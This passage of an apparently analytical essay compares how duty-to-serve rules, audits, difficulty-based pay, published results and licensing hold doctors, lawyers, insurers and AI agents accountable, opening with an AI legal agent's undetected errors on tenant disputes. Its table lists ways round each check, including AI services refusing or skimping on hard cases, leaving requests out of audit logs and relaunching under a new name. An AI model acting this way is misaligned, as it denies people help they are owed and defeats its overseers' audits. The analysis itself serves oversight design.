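Nothing in the package reveals the mistake. The agent refused nobody and spent as much effort as the clause requires. It normally fails in about 119 of the 170 hard disputes it accepts each month, and that number varies by about six by chance. The auditor reruns only declined cases, and even if it reran this one, a second model trained before June would probably make the same error.

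Neither training nor a later fine helps until someone notices the problem. A housing lawyer could find it by reading a sample of the failures, but reading all 119 at half an hour each would take about 60 hours a month. The city will more likely learn of it when one of the tenants finds a lawyer, or when a judge mentions the ordinance in court.

### Doctors, lawyers, insurers and AI agents compared

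The table compares the remedies for each kind of provider. It leaves out training, because only AI agents have a developer who can set what they find rewarding.

| Remedy | Provider | Whom it binds | What an outsider can observe | What they can lose | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Doctors | US hospitals with emergency departments | Complaints and treatment records | Fines and, in theory, Medicare funding | Screen patients poorly |
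| | Lawyers | Barristers | The refusal, but not the diary | Good standing; the right to practice | Claim a full diary or ask for a high fee |
| | Insurers | Sellers of individual and group policies | Applications and enrollments | $100 a day per person affected | Design plans that put off sick people |
| | AI agents | Deployer | Every request, if logged on arrival | Fines or profitable easy cases | Narrow the list of subjects, or skimp |
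| Audit | Doctors | Surgeons and hospitals | Treated patients, but rarely those refused | Reputation | Select on facts missing from the data |
| | Lawyers | Legal aid firms | Claims for payment, but rarely refusals | Fees and future contracts | Turn people away at the first call |
| | Insurers | Private Medicare plans | Records behind a sample of diagnoses | Overpayments | Contest the audit in court |
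| | AI agents | Deployer, with the developer's help | Declined cases, which the auditor can rerun | Fees and fines | Leave requests out of the log |
| Payment for difficulty | Doctors | Doctors paid per patient | Recorded diagnoses | Extra pay for sick patients | Record more illness |
| | Lawyers | Legal aid firms | Hours claimed | Part of the fee | Take quick cases, or stretch long ones |
| | Insurers | Private Medicare plans | Recorded diagnoses | Higher payments for sick members | Upcode, or attract cheaper members |
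| | AI agents | Deployer or vendor | Independent grades and outcomes | The higher price for hard cases | Pick the easier cases within a grade |
| Published results | Doctors | Surgeons and hospitals | Deaths among treated patients | Referrals | Operate on healthier people |
| | Lawyers | Few, as most settlements are private | Some court results | Clients | Decline weak cases |
| | Insurers | Rated health plans | Quality scores | Members and bonuses | Attract healthier members |
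| | AI agents | Deployer and developer | Results for everyone who asked | Customers | Refuse hard cases, or change names |
| License | Doctors | The individual doctor | Complaints and malpractice reports | A career | Decline risky patients |
| | Lawyers | The individual lawyer | Complaints, mainly from clients | A career | Refuse people before they become clients |
| | Insurers | The company | Complaints and finances | The right to sell policies | Leave unprofitable areas |
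| | AI agents | The company running the service | Logs and results on new test cases | The right to run the service | Bring back a near-copy under a new name |
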